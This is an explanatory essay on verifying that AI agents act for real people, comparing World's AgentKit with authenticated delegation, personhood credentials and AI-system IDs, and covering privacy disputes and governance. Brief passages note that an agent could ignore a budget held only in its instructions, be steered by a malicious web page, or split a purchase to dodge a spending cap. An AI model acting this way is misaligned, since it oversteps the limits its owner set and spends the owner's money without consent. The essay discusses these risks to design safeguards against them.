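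Some products come closer, such as Proof's *Delegate Authority*, which is in early access. A verified person uses an existing credential to create a new one that states what the agent may do. A site can then check that the person authorised the delegation and that the agent presenting the new credential is the one it names.

A site that loses money to a human-backed agent therefore has to identify the culprit some other way, and often it can. A shop has a card number and a delivery address, and a payment in USDC leaves a public record that investigators can sometimes trace to an exchange that has the customer's name on record. World probably couldn't help much, because the Orb deletes its images and the proof carries no name. If a service is free and ships nothing, there may be nobody identifiable to sue or charge.

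Leaving out the name protects privacy. Exa needs to know whether a person has used up 100 free searches, and it can count them without a name. If Exa asked for passports, it would hold a list of who had searched for what, which thieves could steal and governments could demand. Someone looking up an illness has good reason to stay off that list. A ban is also a reasonable remedy when the loss is as small as a few free searches, but it becomes less adequate as the possible loss grows. Few people would rent their car to a stranger if their only protection was being able to refuse that stranger next time.

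### Asking before an expensive purchase

For larger actions, Sada's colleagues add a check called a human in the loop, which requires the agent to get its owner's approval first. If Mahere's flight-booking agent, with its $1,000 limit, finds a flight for $1,400, it stops and the owner approves or rejects the booking on their phone. This approval connects the owner to that specific purchase, which the original registration of the wallet does not do.

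If the $1,000 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, a faulty agent can ignore it, or a malicious web page can trick the agent into ignoring it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar flight purchase in *Position*, a paper on delegating authority to AI agents. They warn against giving card details to an agent and trusting it to stay within a budget. They would have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit itself. The service would need to know the limit, and an AgentKit lookup doesn't provide it.

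Even with an enforced limit on each purchase, an agent could book the $1,400 trip without asking for approval by buying two one-way flights at $700 each. A monthly spending cap would catch this but interrupt people more often, and those who get twenty requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

One claimed benefit of approval is preventing payment disputes, in which a customer asks their bank to reverse a charge. Approval could prevent some disputes if the record includes the price, the item and the seller. A customer who approved a $1,400 flight to Lisbon would then find it hard to argue later that the agent had bought it without permission. If the record shows only that a human approved something, the customer can still say they approved a different flight.

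The bank also needs to know that the cardholder approved the purchase. An anonymous proof shows only that a unique person did, so a thief with a stolen card could approve the purchase with their own valid World ID. To prevent this, the seller or the bank would need to link the card to its owner's World ID beforehand, which gives up some of the anonymity.

Approval would not prevent disputes over cancelled flights or parcels that never arrived. Purchases under $1,000, which are probably most of what an agent buys, would have no fresh approval. So approval should reduce one kind of dispute over large purchases, and it needs a more detailed record than proof of personhood provides.

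### The suite for banks

Banks have the most obvious use for such records. On 18 October 2026 Blania presented World's suite for banks and financial firms at Money20/20, a payments industry conference. Abrams reports that it was World's first product for a particular industry. The suite combines the World ID app, a deepfake check for Zoom calls and World ID for Agents, which lets a person delegate what World calls "Proofs" to an agent. The agent then presents them to another company's platform. Abrams does not mention any spending limits or other permissions attached to the Proofs.

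There is still no sign that any bank has adopted the suite. Nusca's newsletter described two investment firms, Bain Capital and VanEck Funds, as adopting the technology, but Abrams lists them as design partners, along with OpenExchange and Outtake. A design partner helps shape a product and may never put it into everyday use. According to the newsletter, the financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees, which suggests that they will first use the technology to check staff on calls, a much smaller step than letting customers' agents move money.

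A bank already has to know its customers by name. When an agent requests a transfer, the bank needs to establish whether the customer approved it. World ID could help if the bank first linked it to the customer's account. The bank's records would then supply the name, which the credential leaves out.

### Identifying the agent and its powers

South and colleagues argue for a fuller form of delegation, in which a website should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the user has permitted the action. An earlier version of the proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, appeared in January 2025, the month Sada first spoke about delegation.

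Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". To have an agent book a holiday, for example, the user first signs in to an OpenID provider, a service that confirms users' identities to other sites, and gets an ID token with information about the user. The user then registers the agent with the same provider, creating a second token that describes the agent. Finally, the user issues a delegation token that authorises the agent to carry out limited tasks, such as booking flights and hotels for up to $2,000.

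The travel site checks the tokens with the provider before it accepts the booking. If the agent asks for a $3,000 hotel, the site can refuse, because the delegation token doesn't cover it. The user could write the permissions in ordinary language, and software would turn them into precise rules that people can audit. Someone with several agents could set the rules for all of them in one place.

The OpenID system is much closer to a power of attorney than AgentKit is, but it is less private. A shop can use the ID token to get more information about the user from the provider, and the provider presumably also learns which shops the agent visits. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both disclosures.

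South and colleagues treat proof of personhood as one part of their framework, so the two approaches can work together. They also describe websites that would block ordinary bots but admit agents linked to verified people, which is essentially Sada's policy. Their framework adds control over what an agent does after it is admitted.

In the talk *AI Agents Need a New Trust Model*, Duchamps (2026), a strategy director at the technology company Thales, called OAuth-style delegation "impractical for highly autonomous systems". One gap Duchamps listed was a "time mismatch", since a user who consents on Monday may not foresee what the agent will do on Thursday. South and colleagues point out that OAuth was designed to keep working when the user is away, but they also doubt that one-time approvals in a browser will scale as agents use more tools. The difficulty applies at least as much to AgentKit,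 where a single registration covers everything the agent does later.

A report from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which works on identity standards, emphasizes delegating only some of one's permissions. For example, a person might let an agent read a calendar but not change it. AgentKit offers no comparable way to delegate only part of a World ID.

The personhood credentials paper of 2024 is the closest to World's approach. Adler, Hitzig and their co-authors came from 25 institutions, including OpenAI, according to TIME. They define a personhood credential by two requirements: an issuer gives each person at most one, and nobody can use it to trace the person from site to site. The paper lists delegation to AI agents as one use, where an agent could show that it acts for a real person without revealing who. The credential need not involve biometrics, and governments or other trusted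 institutions could issue it. AgentKit meets the first requirement but appears to fail the second if every site sees the same identifier.

Alan Chan, who also worked on the authenticated delegation paper, and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, have its own identifier. An investigator could use the identifier to find out which system caused an incident and whom to contact to shut it down. It would also help a site deal with a faulty product that thousands of customers use. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extends the idea to tools for tying an agent's actions to a user or company, and for detecting and undoing harm.

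The proposals answer different questions:

| Proposal | Is there a person? | Which person? | Which agent? | With what permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentKit | Yes | An anonymous identifier | A wallet, which any software could use | No |
| Personhood credentials | Yes | No, by design | No | No |
| Authenticated delegation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IDs for AI systems | Only if linked to a user | Only if linked to a user | Yes | No |

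The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on standards for agents as well. A passkey is a key stored on a phone or computer that replaces a password and lets a site check which account holder is signing in. A standard for agents also has to cover what the account holder has allowed the agent to do.

### Hostile agents with valid credentials

Annett, Keagle and Giordano (2025) raised a security objection in *The Orb's Eye* in July 2025, before AgentKit existed. The three, who were at the US National Defense University but wrote in their own names, warned that a hostile actor in control of agents with delegated World IDs could use them for espionage, influence campaigns or money laundering. They want delegation restricted to auditable agents approved in advance, with control returning to a human by default if something goes wrong.

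World can reply that a cap per person limits what any one operator can do. Such a cap works well against a lone spammer but less well against a state, which can recruit, pay or coerce thousands of people to lend their credentials. Having 5,000 real World IDs might even make an influence campaign more convincing, since readers would see a badge on every account. Espionage needs even fewer agents, although a World ID doesn't by itself give access to secret files.

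Approving agents in advance would make some of this harder. But AgentKit's signature doesn't show which software is running, so a site would need something like Chan's identifiers to enforce approval. Whoever approved the agents would also gain power over which ones people may use, and a large company could get its agent approved more easily than a programmer who had built one at home.

One of the essay's less plausible scenarios is that adversaries could use biometric data from Orb-like devices to develop "precision pathogens". A weapon aimed at a person's genes would need genetic data, which an iris scan doesn't collect. The essay's concern about a compromised system is more plausible, because people can replace a password but not an iris.

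Annett and colleagues also want World to keep biometric data only during live verification and to prove cryptographically that it has deleted the rest. World could not then limit each person to one ID, because the Orb has to compare each newcomer with people already enrolled.

### Bans that last and the right to delete

World's dispute with German data protection regulators centres on the same conflict. A ban lasts only if the banned person cannot delete their record and enrol again, so the system has to keep a record of everyone, including the great majority who have never abused anything.

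Tools for Humanity argues that the derived codes it keeps are legally anonymous, and the Orb deletes the only copies of the keys that would decrypt them. European law gives people rights over their personal data, but Kieran, then chief privacy officer, told TIME that users "cannot delete data that is not personal data".

TIME's reporter called the privacy claims "what feels like a sleight of hand", because an Orb would still recognise someone who had deleted their data and come back. The objection is serious because the codes help enforce bans by singling out a returning person, so it is hard to regard them as unrelated to that person. The company's best reply is that recognition happens only when the person chooses to stand in front of an Orb again, and that even then it doesn't reveal their name.

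The German regulator, which had found "fundamental data protection issues", was still reassessing its deletion order in late May 2025, so the legal question was open. A workable compromise might be for World to keep the codes for a limited time, such as a year, after a request to delete them. This would make short bans effective without keeping the codes indefinitely.

### Who controls the credential

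If many websites require a World ID, whoever runs the system can influence who gets online and on what terms. TIME raised this concern about Altman in particular, because he benefits from the spread of AI content and could gain significant influence over a leading defence against it. Critics cited by The Defiant argue more broadly that a global identity system built on iris scans carries risks that even clever cryptography can't remove.

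Altman told TIME it would be bad "if an early crew had a lot of control over the protocol", and that the answer is decentralization. Tools for Humanity has committed to handing control of the protocol to its users over time. It would remain a for-profit company, but other companies could compete with it by building their own apps or even their own Orbs.

The code that World published in April 2026 is a step in this direction, since outsiders can check it for flaws and build compatible products. Publishing it does not by itself change who sets the enrolment rules or who runs the servers that hold the derived codes. TIME also noted that Altman has made idealistic promises before that later shifted, and its main example was OpenAI's move from a nonprofit to a for-profit structure.

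Competition is harder here than in most software because each person must be counted only once. If a rival built its own Orb and kept its own records, the same person could enrol with both companies and count as two. To prevent this, the rival would need to check newcomers against World's records, and would then depend on whoever controls them. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that no single one can shut people out, even though a person could hold one credential from each. On a website that accepted five issuers, a person could have at most five identities.

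World has so far chosen the stricter count, which makes the promise to share control more important. In a 2023 white paper, Tools for Humanity called building a community-based system of governance "perhaps the most formidable challenge of the entire project".
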